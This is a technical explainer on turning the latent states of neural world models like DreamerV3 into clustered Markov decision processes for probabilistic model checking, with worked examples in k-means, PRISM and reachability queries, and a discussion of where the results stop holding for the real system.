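# Clustering the latent states of neural world models into finite models for model checking

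## World models, latent states and model checking

A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. Robots and game-playing agents use world models to try out actions without carrying them out. The network represents the current situation as a vector of real numbers, called the latent state. A model checker is a program that computes whether, or with what probability, a finite model satisfies a stated property such as "the robot never hits a wall". A common way to build a finite model from these vectors is to group latent states into clusters, count how often the system passes from one cluster to another, and use the normalised counts as transition probabilities. Model checking then covers every course of events the finite model allows, rather than only those that happened to occur in testing. It is harder to establish how far the results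 hold for the original network or the environment it models.

### What a world model contains

Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers apply the term "world model" to predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators. Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that the term names a function rather than an architecture. Zhu separates models that predict future observations, such as the next camera image, from models that predict in a latent space. Clustering latent states requires a latent-space model. The standard example is the model used by the Dreamer family of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from experience to collect reward.

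Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third generation, DreamerV3. Write $x_t$ for the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. The core of the world model is then:

- a sequence model, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, which carries memory forward in a recurrent part $h_t$;
- an encoder, $s_t \sim q(s_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, which combines that memory with the new observation and samples a second part, $s_t$;
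- a dynamics predictor, $\hat{s}_t \sim p(\hat{s}_t \mid h_t)$, which guesses the sampled part without the observation;
- a reward predictor, $\hat{r}_t \sim p(\hat{r}_t \mid h_t, s_t)$.

Another network predicts whether the episode continues, and a further one reconstructs the observation. The latent state is the pair $z_t = (h_t, s_t)$, although the Dreamer papers use $z$ for the sampled part alone. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the design separates deterministic memory from stochastic uncertainty.

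A rollout is a sequence of latent states and actions. In a real rollout, the agent acts in the environment and the encoder receives each new observation. In an imagined rollout, the dynamics predictor replaces the encoder, and the network uses its own output as input. Dreamer agents learn their behaviour almost entirely from imagined rollouts. DreamerV2, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), learned from 468 billion imagined latent states per game, compared with 50 million real inputs. Each imagined rollout lasted only 15 steps.

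These vectors are long. At DreamerV3's default size of 200 million parameters, $h_t$ alone has 8,192 entries. DreamerV2 has 600 recurrent units, and the sampled part of its state consists of 32 categorical variables with 32 classes each.

A single video frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so a useful latent state has to summarise earlier observations as well. Kim therefore treats it as a function of the whole history of observations and actions. Training determines what information the latent state keeps. DreamerV3's loss function penalises poor reconstruction of the observation, poor prediction of reward and episode end, and disagreement between the encoder and the dynamics predictor. Training on this loss does not guarantee that the latent state contains the information a later user needs. Kim points out that a latent state can support good forecasts of future observations and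 still lack distinctions that affect reward or the choice of action.

DreamerV2's latent state may leave out the ball in the Atari game Video Pinball. The model did comparatively badly on this game, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that the ball, which occupies a single pixel, contributes too little to the reconstruction loss to shape the latent state. If the latent state does not encode the ball's position, clustering cannot recover it.

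World models are now strong enough that people want to rely on them. DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft by playing it. Its successor Dreamer 4, presented in Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, learned to do so from offline data alone, by practising inside its world model.

### Markov decision processes and policies

The finite model that clustering produces is a Markov decision process (MDP). In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial on the model checker Storm, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) define an MDP as a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a labelling. The transition function $P(s, a, s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The labelling marks each state with the facts that hold there, such as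 "goal" or "crash". An MDP may also assign rewards to actions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A four-state example comes from Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, who simplified it from a model of hospital treatment:

| State | Label | Action | Next state (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | a0 | 1 (0.7), 2 (0.3) |
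| 0 | none | a1 | 1 (0.4), 3 (0.6) |
| 1 | none | a0 | 2 (0.8), 3 (0.2) |
| 2 | survival | end | 2 (1.0) |
| 3 | death | end | 3 (1.0) |

The table leaves open which action to take in state 0. A policy settles that. In general a policy may depend on the whole path so far; a memoryless policy depends on the current state alone, and it may choose at random. Once the policy $\pi$ is fixed, no choices remain and the MDP turns into a Markov chain, a system with a single distribution over next states in each state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compute its probabilities as a weighted sum:

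$$P^{\pi}(s, s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s, a, s')$$

If the policy chooses a0 or a1 with equal probability in state 0, the induced chain moves from state 0 to state 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, to survival with probability 0.15 and to death with probability 0.30.

### What a model checker takes in and returns

A probabilistic model checker takes a model and a property. It returns yes or no if the property contains a threshold ("the probability of a crash is below 1%"), or the probability itself if the user asks for it. On request, it can also return a policy that achieves that probability. Storm and PRISM are two widely used checkers.

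The basic quantity is the reachability probability: the probability of ever reaching a state with a given label, or of reaching one within a given number of steps. In the notation that PRISM's *The P operator* sets out, `F` stands for "eventually", and `Pmax` and `Pmin` range over all policies. Two typical queries are:

- `Pmax=? [F "goal"]`: what is the highest probability, over all policies, of eventually reaching a goal state?
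- `Pmin=? [F "crash"]`: what is the lowest probability, over all policies, of eventually crashing?

Writing `F<=7` in place of `F` limits either query to seven steps.

The sepsis example, with "survival" as the goal and "death" as the crash, is small enough to solve by hand. Always choosing a0 gives a survival probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, and choosing a1 in state 0 gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. So `Pmax` for survival is 0.86, and `Pmin` for death is 0.14. The coin-tossing policy gives a survival probability of 0.59.

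A low `Pmin` for a crash means only that some policy keeps the risk low, and that policy may be to stand still. The worst case over all policies is `Pmax=? [F "crash"]`. The risk under one particular policy is `P=? [F "crash"]`, computed on the Markov chain induced by that policy.

For larger models the checker solves a system of equations. Let $v(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching the goal from state $s$. Then $v(s) = 1$ in goal states, and in every other state

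$$v(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s, a, s')\, v(s')$$

The answer is the smallest non-negative solution; for `Pmin`, a minimum replaces the maximum. The equations contain only transition probabilities and labels. In Gross's sepsis model, each state represents a patient condition with 47 clinical features, but the transition model that Storm analyses identifies the state by an integer. A checker therefore cannot detect that a state combines dissimilar situations or that a transition probability is wrong.

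### From latent vectors to a finite model

A Dreamer-style world model already resembles an MDP, because its next latent state depends only on the current latent state and the action, and it predicts rewards. However, it lacks a finite set of states. Storm's Python tools build a model by generating successors from the initial state until no new states appear. With real-valued latent vectors, this process would not end, because two latent states almost never match in every entry.

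Categorical latents are finite in number, but DreamerV2's 32 variables with 32 classes each allow 32^32 combinations, about 1.5 × 10^48, not counting the recurrent part of the state. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Planning under Uncertainty in Unknown Models*, judge this to be beyond what formal methods can handle in practice or in theory, and add that the recurrent part makes the state space and transition function hard to extract. For comparison, the full version of the children's board game in the Storm tutorial has around 22,500 states. In one of Gross and Spieker's benchmarks, a model with 15,625 states took about 22 minutes to build and check, with nearly all of that time spent on building.

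Every combination is reachable in DreamerV3. To keep training stable, it mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical prediction, which gives every combination a positive probability at every step.

Demand for verification has grown regardless. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) calls for "verifiable world models", which a checker could analyse while the agent is still learning. The paper says a main limit of existing synthesis methods is that they need explicit, finite models. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) lists further obstacles: latent vectors have many dimensions, the learned dynamics may be inaccurate, and someone has to translate physical constraints into constraints on these vectors. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) reports finding no earlier method with correctness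 guarantees for both that translation and the learned dynamics.

According to *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), the literature on world models mostly evaluates them on predictive fidelity. The same paper reports that the most rigorous guarantee in this literature so far concerns the structure of the latent representation, under restrictive assumptions, and does not limit the error of any particular prediction.

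Clustering sidesteps the size problem by building a finite model from data. The usual procedure fits in five lines:

1. Record rollouts, real or imagined, as sequences of latent states and actions.
2. Cluster the latent states, usually with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres.
3. Count how often each action leads from each cluster to each other cluster, and divide by the total to get probabilities.
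4. Label the clusters with the facts that the property mentions, such as "goal" and "crash".
5. Check the resulting clustered MDP with PRISM or Storm.

Some groups avoid the clustering step by training small discrete latents for verification from the start.

### Environment, world model and clustered MDP

A reachability probability can now refer to three different objects. The environment is the real system or the simulator in which the agent acts. The world model is the network's approximation of it, with infinitely many or astronomically many latent states. The clustered MDP is the finite table that the checker receives. "The probability of a crash" has a value in each, and the three values need not agree. For one policy and one property, call them $p_{env}$, $p_{wm}$ and $p_{cl}$. Then

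$$|p_{env} - p_{cl}| \le |p_{env} - p_{wm}| + |p_{wm} - p_{cl}|$$

The checker computes $p_{cl}$, to a stated precision. Neither gap on the right-hand side enters its calculation.

In Delgrange's example of a gap between the environment and the world model, a delivery robot has trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. Its world model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, because the training data contained no forklift traffic there. A perfect clustering of that world model would reproduce the mistake. A separate gap, between the world model and the clustered MDP, arises because merging many latent states into one loses detail. A more accurate network does not by itself close this second gap.

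Counts from imagined rollouts describe the world model. The dynamics predictor plays no part in counts from real rollouts, which describe the environment as the encoder represents it.

Gross's full sepsis model shows how easy it is to confuse a finite model with the system it represents. The model is a Markov decision process (MDP) built from about 17,000 patient records. Its states come from clusters of patient conditions, based on clinical measurements rather than a world model's latent vectors. Gross describes the model-checking results as hard bounds on achievable outcomes. They are hard bounds for the MDP, but they hold for patients only to the extent that its transition probabilities are correct.

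### Bisimulation, the ideal grouping

Grouping states by bisimulation preserves every property a model checker could check. All members of a group have the same labels and rewards, and for every action they have the same probabilities of moving to each group. That is, if $z$ and $z'$ belong to the same group, then $P(C \mid z, a) = P(C \mid z', a)$ for every action $a$ and every group $C$. Members may differ in any other way. For example, two views of a corridor with different wallpaper can share a group if the difference doesn't affect labels, rewards or later movement.

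When the condition holds, the grouped model gives the same reachability probabilities as the original, whichever member of a group the system is in. When it fails, no single probability is right for the whole group. For example, if one latent state leads to a crash with probability 0.1 and another in the same cluster does so with probability 0.3, the clustered MDP must still use one probability for both.

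Exact bisimulation is a strict requirement for a neural network, because two latent states will rarely give any outcome exactly the same probability. Researchers therefore also use bisimulation metrics, which Delgrange describes as measuring how far two states differ in their rewards and transition probabilities. Standard k-means compares positions in the latent space rather than either of these quantities, so it will find a bisimulation only if the network has placed latent states with the same future close together and states with different futures apart.

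## Collecting latent states and clustering them

The first half of the procedure turns rollouts into a list of vectors and sorts the vectors into groups. Each choice in these steps can change the resulting finite model.

### Which vector to record

According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the whole Dreamer line and many later models split the latent state into a recurrent part $h_t$ and a sampled part $s_t$, so researchers often have to choose whether to record $h_t$, $s_t$ or both. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained such a model on LunarLander, a simulated Moon-landing game, with 256 entries in $h_t$ and 16 in $s_t$. A new observation corrects only $s_t$, which then helps to produce $h_{t+1}$ one step later. Clusters of $h_t$ alone therefore miss the latest observation, while clusters of $s_t$ alone may miss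 older information that still affects what happens next.

Recording both parts of the latent state is safer because the next latent state depends on both. In DreamerV3, the network that chooses actions also reads both (Hafner et al.). But the longer part can dominate the distances between latent states. If all 272 entries of the LunarLander model's latent state varied equally, the recurrent part would account for 94% of the average squared distance.

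Sampling adds noise, because encoding the same observation twice can give two different values of $s_t$. One remedy is to record the mean or the class probabilities from which the network samples. This discards some information, because the next step depends on the sample drawn.

The first few vectors of a rollout may be unreliable. *DHP* (2025), a paper on hierarchical planning, reports that this type of recurrent model works poorly on single observations because it builds its state from a sequence. Smolyanskiy and Shock give their model five logged steps before it predicts 15 more. Dropping such warm-up steps keeps states built from too few observations out of the clusters, but the finite model still needs an initial state.

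### Which rollouts to use

The policy that collects the data determines which latent states appear and how often. A skilled pilot rarely crashes, so their rollouts may contain too few crashes to form a cluster. Smolyanskiy and Shock's 872 human-piloted episodes deliberately mix clean landings, near misses and crashes. Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, recorded a game-playing agent that usually took the action it rated best and occasionally a random one.

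Data can also be collected in rounds. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) presents CASTLE, which does this but clusters environment states rather than latent ones. CASTLE starts with 2,500 episodes from a trained agent. In each later round, it computes a policy on the current finite model, runs that policy for 50 episodes and adds the results to the data, so the data also cover the regions these policies reach.

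Imagined rollouts are easy to generate, but DreamerV3 starts them from replayed inputs, so they begin where real data already exist. Their latent states may also be distributed differently from encoded ones. DreamerV3 penalises disagreement between the encoder and the dynamics predictor only when their Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeds 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so smaller differences can persist. Cluster centres fitted to real rollouts may therefore fit imagined ones less well.

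### The k-means algorithm

Given $N$ recorded vectors and a chosen number $k$, k-means looks for clusters $C_1, \dots, C_k$ with centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ that minimise

$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{z \in C_j} \lVert z - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Software packages often call $J$ the inertia. Finding the true minimum is NP-hard in general, as Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, notes, so nearly everyone uses a heuristic known as Lloyd's algorithm. It alternates two steps:

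1. Assign each vector to the nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the centroid of its cluster, meaning the average of the vectors in it.

Neither step can increase $J$, and there are finitely many ways to assign the vectors, so the algorithm eventually stops. One round takes on the order of $Nkd$ operations for vectors with $d$ entries. For 120,000 vectors of 512 entries and 20 clusters, this is about 1.2 billion operations per round.

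Take six latent states with two entries each, and let $k = 2$. Suppose the starting centres are A and B. The first assignment step gives:

| Latent state | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C (0, 2) | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| D (1, 2) | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| E (5, 0) | 25 | 16 | 2 |
| F (5, 2) | 29 | 20 | 2 |

At this point $J = 44$. The second step moves the centres to (0, 1) and (3, 1), which lowers $J$ to 22 and completes one iteration. In the next iteration B and D switch to cluster 1, the centres move to (0.5, 1) and (5, 1), and $J$ falls to 7. After that the clusters stay fixed at {A, B, C, D} and {E, F}, which give the lowest possible $J$ for two clusters.

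Different initial centres can lead to a worse clustering. If the initial centres are A and C, the algorithm groups the bottom row {A, B, E} and the top row {C, D, F}. The centres move to (2, 0) and (2, 2). Every point is then nearest to its own centre, so the algorithm stops at $J = 28$. This is a local optimum, and its $J$ is four times that of the best solution.

The usual precaution is k-means++ seeding, which picks the first centre at random and each later centre with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. If A is the first centre, C has a 4/64 chance (about 6%) of being picked second, compared with 20% if all remaining points were equally likely. Practitioners also run the algorithm from several starts and keep the result with the lowest $J$.

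A new latent state gets the same preprocessing as the original data, then joins the cluster with the nearest centre. This rule assigns every vector to a cluster, however little it resembles the data, so (2, 1) and (−400, 1) both join cluster 1. A large distance to the nearest centre is a useful warning that the finite model has no state for the current situation.

### Scaling and dimension reduction

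Most people preprocess the vectors before clustering, and this alone can change which grouping is best. Multiplying the second entry of each of the six points by 5 leaves $J$ at 28 for the split by row but raises it to 151 for the split into left and right. The split by row, which was a poor local optimum, is now the best grouping.

The scale of a latent axis is weak evidence of its importance, because a network can stretch the axis and shrink the weights applied to it without changing its predictions. Smolyanskiy and Shock propose a measure that estimates how much of what the reward predictor uses is visible in observations. They warn against comparing its raw value across different models because it depends on Euclidean lengths in the latent space, which rescaling can change without changing a model's predictions.

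A common response is to standardise every entry to zero mean and unit variance, which stops large entries from dominating. Tappler and colleagues first apply a power transformation to make lopsided distributions more symmetrical. However, standardising also gives an entry that contains only noise the same weight as one that tracks the distance to a wall.

Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes and keeps the few along which the data vary most. Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *DeepCruiser*, apply it to the hidden states of speech-recognition networks and ignore differences along the remaining axes. This is harmless if those axes hold noise, but they may also hold important information. In the Atari game Seaquest, a few pixels show whether the player's submarine has picked up a diver. Having a diver aboard determines whether surfacing refills the air supply or costs a life, as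 Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) note in *Graying the black box*. PCA removes this information if the latent space represents it along a direction of low variance.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) keeps the axes that best separate states in which the agent was recorded taking different actions. The number of axes is at most one fewer than the number of actions, so LunarLander, with four actions, has at most three. Tappler and colleagues argue that the reduction loses little if the agent's action remains as predictable as before. This is reasonable for imitating the agent but less reassuring for a safety check, because an agent may take the same action in a safe state and a dangerous one, and LDA is not designed to separate states that share an action. In their LunarLander experiment, policies computed from the LDA-based model landed 35% of the time, compared with 81% for hand-chosen features.

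t-SNE is a nonlinear method, designed mainly for visualisation, that places similar vectors close together on a map of two or three dimensions. Zahavy and colleagues used it on 120,000 activation vectors from a deep Q-network, a network that estimates the value of each action, after PCA had cut them from 512 entries to 50. Ben Zrihem and colleagues clustered the two map coordinates together with the network's value estimate. Such maps tend to show well-separated islands, but the width of the gaps between islands is a poor guide to distances in the original space. Standard t-SNE also provides no formula for placing a new vector on an existing map, which makes it awkward for a finite model that has to track a running system.

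### Choosing the number of clusters

Minimising the objective $J$ is not enough to choose $k$, because adding centres lowers the minimum until it reaches zero. For the six points (before rescaling), the lowest possible values of $J$ with one to six clusters are 34, 7, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0. In the elbow method, we plot these values against $k$ and choose the point where the curve flattens, here $k = 2$.

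Schubert argues that people should stop using it. In his examples the curve looks much the same for three clear clusters, for one normal distribution and for uniformly scattered points. The two axes have unrelated units, so the apparent angle of the bend depends on how one draws the plot. One of the older alternatives he recommends is the variance ratio criterion, which picks the $k$ with the highest value of

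$$\frac{(J_1 - J_k)/(k-1)}{J_k/(N-k)}$$

where $J_k$ is the objective with $k$ clusters. On a test set made of 25 blobs it recovered 25, while all the elbow rules he tried failed. It too will divide uniform data into clusters if nobody inspects the scores. Latent states that change smoothly over time may well lack separate blobs, in which case there is no correct number to recover.

A second approach is to choose the number of clusters, $k$, by how well the finite model predicts. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) starts with two clusters and adds one at a time until the extracted model agrees with the network's classifications on a required share of inputs, such as 90%. For a world model, the natural counterpart is accuracy on rollouts that were not used for clustering or for counting transitions. This accuracy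 need not keep rising with $k$, because more clusters leave less data for estimating the transitions from each one. With 100,000 recorded transitions and four actions, 100 clusters leave an average of 250 transitions for each cluster and action, and 1,000 clusters leave only 25.

Another way to choose the number of clusters is to compute a policy from the finite model and test it in the environment. Tappler and colleagues found that more clusters gave better policies but took more computation. They used up to 512, although the elbow method pointed to about 128. Human readability may matter too. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) chose 40 states in *DeepSeer* to balance accuracy against the effort of reading a diagram. The full sepsis model that Gross checked has 716 clusters.

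These criteria select different values of $k$ because they measure different things. The elbow is based on distances, while held-out accuracy is an average over predictions, so rare events have little effect on it. Policy performance depends mainly on whether the model ranks actions correctly. In the four-state sepsis example, a model that put the survival probability under a0 at 0.60 instead of 0.86 would still rank a0 above a1, which has a survival probability of 0.32. The policy would be just as good, but the reported probability would be badly wrong. Good policy performance is therefore weak evidence that $k$ is large enough for model checking.

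### Other ways to form the groups

| Method | What it optimises | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Sum of squared distances to centres | More centres where data are dense |
| Gaussian mixture | Likelihood of the data under $k$ normal distributions | Clusters of different shapes and sizes |
| Grid | Nothing; the user fixes $m$ intervals per axis | $m^d$ cells for $d$ dimensions |
| k-centre | Largest distance from any vector to its centre | Outliers get centres of their own |
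| k-means with a temporal window | Squared distances summed over neighbouring time steps | Fewer switches between clusters |

A Gaussian mixture gives each latent state a probability of belonging to each cluster, and the finite model usually takes the most probable one. Fitting clusters of unrestricted shape to 272-entry vectors would require 37,128 covariance numbers per cluster. Wang and colleagues run PCA before fitting the mixture. *Exploring the Edges of Latent State Clusters for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Cui and Zhu, 2024) clusters the latent states of a Dreamer-type model and uses one shared variance instead.

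Grids have the advantage that the size of every cell is known in advance. Du and colleagues use one after PCA. Without PCA, even two intervals per axis would divide a 272-dimensional space into about $7.6 \times 10^{81}$ cells, nearly all of them empty. Wang and colleagues rejected grids because the number of cells grows so quickly with dimension, and because new vectors can fall outside the range of the original data.

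The k-centre objective suits rare events better than k-means does. Suppose 10,000 ordinary latent states lie at an average squared distance of 1 from their centre, and five crash states lie at distance 10. The crash states add only 500 to $J$. An extra centre that reduces the ordinary states' contribution by 6% lowers $J$ by 600, so k-means would place it there rather than give the crash states their own cluster. Under the k-centre objective, the extra centre goes to the crash states. Farthest-point sampling, a simple greedy method, repeatedly adds the vector farthest from all existing centres, and the resulting radius is at most twice the smallest possible. Duan and colleagues use it to initialise their mixture. However, k-centre can also give a single faulty vector its own cluster.

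Zahavy and colleagues developed the temporal window because standard clustering methods assume independent data, whereas successive states in a rollout resemble each other. They assign $z_t$ to the centre that minimises

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t+w} \lVert z_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Ben Zrihem and colleagues set $w = 2$, so each cluster assignment depends on five consecutive states. The window reduces rapid switching between clusters, but it can also hide a brief event. It requires $w$ future states, and the same latent vector can be assigned to different clusters on different rollouts, so the finite model's state is no longer a function of the latent state.

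None of these objectives includes the transition function, the reward or the property to be checked, so changing "goal" to "crash" in the query would not move the cluster centres. Even if A always led to the goal and B always led to a crash, the best k-means solution for the six points would still put A and B in the same cluster, with $J = 7$.

Some groups add information about behaviour in other ways. Ben Zrihem and colleagues generate many candidate clusterings and keep the one whose transitions between clusters have the lowest entropy, meaning they are the most predictable. This makes sense for a deterministic game and a nearly deterministic player, but putting every state in one cluster would give the lowest possible entropy, zero. Duan and colleagues retrain the latent space so that squared distance approximates the number of steps between two states. They average the step counts in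 the two directions, so a drop that takes one step down and 99 steps to climb back counts as 50 either way.

Without such additions, the method relies on the assumption, stated by Dong and colleagues, that nearby hidden states behave alike. Training does not ensure this. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Cloning Deterministic Worlds* that a latent space trained mainly for reconstruction need not keep true neighbours together.

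## Counting transitions and checking the resulting model

After clustering, a rollout is a sequence of clusters and actions, such as Start, slow, Narrow, slow, Goal. The remaining steps are to turn many such sequences into a table of probabilities, attach labels and run the model checker. The arithmetic is easy, but the data rarely determine every entry in the table, and the model checker's result can depend on how one fills in the missing entries.

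### The count estimate

Let $N(i,a)$ be the number of times the agent took action $a$ in cluster $i$, and $N(i,a,j)$ the number of those times that the next latent state fell in cluster $j$. The estimated transition probability is

$$\hat{P}(j \mid i,a) = \frac{N(i,a,j)}{N(i,a)}$$

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, used this formula to build the sepsis model that Gross later checked. They divided patient records into four-hour blocks, clustered the blocks with k-means and counted the moves between clusters. Du and colleagues use the same formula for speech-recognition networks, with groups of similar inputs in place of actions.

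As an example, take a robot that has to get through a narrow passage. It can drive slowly or fast, and its latent states form four clusters:

| Cluster | Action | Tries | To Start | To Narrow | To Goal | To Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | slow | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Start | fast | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow | slow | 50 | 0 | 19 | 30 | 1 |
| Narrow | fast | 50 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 |

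Dividing each row by its number of tries gives the clustered MDP. In the PRISM language, which Storm also reads, it looks like this:

```
mdp

module clustered
  // 0 = Start, 1 = Narrow, 2 = Goal, 3 = Crash
  c : [0..3] init 0;

  [slow] c=0 -> 0.60:(c'=1) + 0.40:(c'=0);
  [fast] c=0 -> 0.90:(c'=1) + 0.10:(c'=0);
  [slow] c=1 -> 0.60:(c'=2) + 0.38:(c'=1) + 0.02:(c'=3);
  [fast] c=1 -> 0.80:(c'=2) + 0.20:(c'=3);
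  [end]  c=2 -> 1.00:(c'=2);
  [end]  c=3 -> 1.00:(c'=3);
endmodule

label "goal"  = c=2;
label "crash" = c=3;
```

Each command specifies an action, a condition on the current cluster, and the possible next clusters with their probabilities. The prime in `c'` marks the new value. A script would normally write the file for larger models, such as Gross's sepsis model, which has 112,821 transitions.

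### Solving the example

For `Pmax=? [F "goal"]`, let $v_S$ and $v_N$ be the best probabilities of reaching Goal from Start and from Narrow. If the robot always drives slowly in Narrow, then

$$v_N = 0.6 + 0.38\,v_N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_N = \frac{0.6}{0.62} \approx 0.968$$

Driving fast in Narrow gives only 0.8, so slow is better. In Start the choice makes no difference, because both actions eventually lead to Narrow with probability 1, so $v_S = v_N \approx 0.968$. The choice in Start matters when there is a deadline. The query `Pmax=? [F<=2 "goal"]` allows two steps, and the best policy drives fast in both, reaching the goal with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

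For `Pmin=? [F "crash"]`, the same calculation gives 0.02/0.62 ≈ 0.032. The two unbounded answers add up to 1 because every policy in this model ends in either Goal or Crash.

A checker has to treat Crash separately when it computes the probability of reaching Goal. The only action there leads back to Crash, so its equation is $v = v$, which any number satisfies. Volk and colleagues show one way to handle this. A graph search first finds all states from which no path leads to the goal and sets their value to 0. A linear program then looks for the smallest values that satisfy one inequality per action. In the example it minimises $v_S + v_N$ subject to

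$$v_N \ge 0.6 + 0.38\,v_N, \quad v_N \ge 0.8, \quad v_S \ge 0.4\,v_S + 0.6\,v_N, \quad v_S \ge 0.1\,v_S + 0.9\,v_N$$

The solution is again 0.968 for both.

These answers can depend heavily on a few observations. Suppose one of the 19 slow tries that stayed in Narrow had ended in a crash instead. The row's counts would then be 30, 18 and 2, and the lowest crash probability would be 0.04/0.64 = 0.0625. Changing one transition out of 300 nearly doubles the reported risk. If the single recorded crash had been a stay, the reported risk would be zero. When the true crash probability is 2%, 50 tries contain no crash 36% of the time.

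Larger models can be just as sensitive. Volk and colleagues let each face of the die in their board game have a probability between 5/36 and 7/36, rather than 1/6. The best achievable probability of winning, 0.63 with a fair die, then ranges from 0.43 to 0.80.

### What the answer is exact about

Storm's default precision is $10^{-6}$. When Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1, the computed probability of winning was 0.582 instead of 0.631. Users can make this numerical error very small by setting a tighter precision.

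Within that precision, the checker's answer is exact only for the clustered MDP. The file doesn't record how the probabilities were obtained. One crash in 50 tries and 20,000 crashes in a million both become 0.02, and the checker returns 0.032 in either case. Confidence intervals on the transition probabilities, which Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) discuss in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, would distinguish the two cases. The file also doesn't record the choices someone made while filling in the table. A different choice produces a different MDP, for which the checker's answer is equally exact.

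### Actions with little or no data

If the agent never took action $a$ in cluster $i$, the count estimate is 0/0. The simplest remedy is to leave the action out. The definition of an MDP allows this, and in PRISM it means omitting the command. But the checker then covers fewer policies. If the data contained no fast driving in Narrow, the worst-case query `Pmax=? [F "crash"]` would return 0.032 instead of 0.20, even though driving fast would be just as dangerous.

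A model should omit an action only if the system does not offer it, but an action may be missing from the data because the agent never tried it. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the system returns an error message and stays in the same state when the agent tries an unavailable action. These errors distinguish unavailable actions from untried ones, but only if the agent tries every action.

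Actions tried only a few times can distort the result more than actions never tried. Suppose the robot had tried a third action in Narrow, driving sideways, three times and reached Goal each time. The count estimate would be 1, so the checker would report that the robot can reach Goal with certainty. But an action that crashes 30% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about a third of the time. Maximizing over policies favors actions with such lucky estimates, and a model with more actions and clusters is likely to contain more of these estimates.

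Choudhary and colleagues seem to have had this problem with the sepsis data. They drop an action from a cluster if doctors took it too rarely there. With a cut-off of five occurrences, the best policy in the model kept 96% of patients alive, compared with 77% in the actual records. With a cut-off of 20, the figure fell to 88%. They suspect that the 96% policy exploited rare treatments that had turned out well by chance. When they removed actions at random, results varied more in the model with the lower cut-off, which supports this explanation. A model checker would compute both survival figures to the same precision, even if the higher one depended on a few chance outcomes.

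Some software requires every action to be available in every state, so Choudhary and colleagues give each dropped action the average transition probabilities of the remaining ones. This leaves the highest and lowest reachability probabilities unchanged, because choosing the dropped action amounts to picking one of the others at random. They decided against making dropped actions lead straight to death, since this would invent outcomes and distort comparisons between learning algorithms. That pessimistic rule has some appeal for a safety check, but it quickly makes the worst-case result useless. If fast driving in Narrow had no data and was assumed to lead to Crash, `Pmax=? [F "crash"]` would be 1.

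The cut-off also limits what the worst case covers. Gross reports that survival in the sepsis model is at least 63.3% under any policy, but the model includes only treatments that doctors gave reasonably often to similar patients. Survival could be lower under treatments the model leaves out, such as those no doctor would choose.

### Smoothing

Smoothing adds a small number $\alpha$ to every count, so that no transition has probability zero. With $k$ clusters the estimate becomes

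$$\hat{P}_\alpha(j \mid i,a) = \frac{N(i,a,j) + \alpha}{N(i,a) + \alpha k}$$

After smoothing, an action without data leads to every cluster with probability $1/k$. In the robot example, smoothing the four observed rows with $\alpha = 1$ raises the lowest crash probability from 0.032 to 0.070. Part of the increase comes from a direct transition from Start to Crash that never appears in the data.

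The effect grows with the number of clusters. With 1,000 clusters and 25 tries per action, $\alpha = 1$ adds 1,000 invented transitions to 25 real ones, so the uniform distribution makes up 98% of the result. A much smaller $\alpha$ avoids this, but even tiny probabilities matter if the query has no time limit. If every action in every cluster has some chance of a crash and the task has no final goal state, the robot will eventually crash with probability 1, whatever it does. Smoothing is thus safer for queries with few steps than for unbounded ones.

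### Where episodes begin and end

Recordings stop at Goal and Crash, so these clusters have no outgoing counts. The usual solution is to give each one a self-loop with probability 1, as in the PRISM file above. But some simulators restart automatically, so the entry after a crash is the first state of a new episode. If the counting script counts this step as a transition, Crash leads back to Start, the robot gets unlimited attempts, and the probability of reaching Goal becomes 1.

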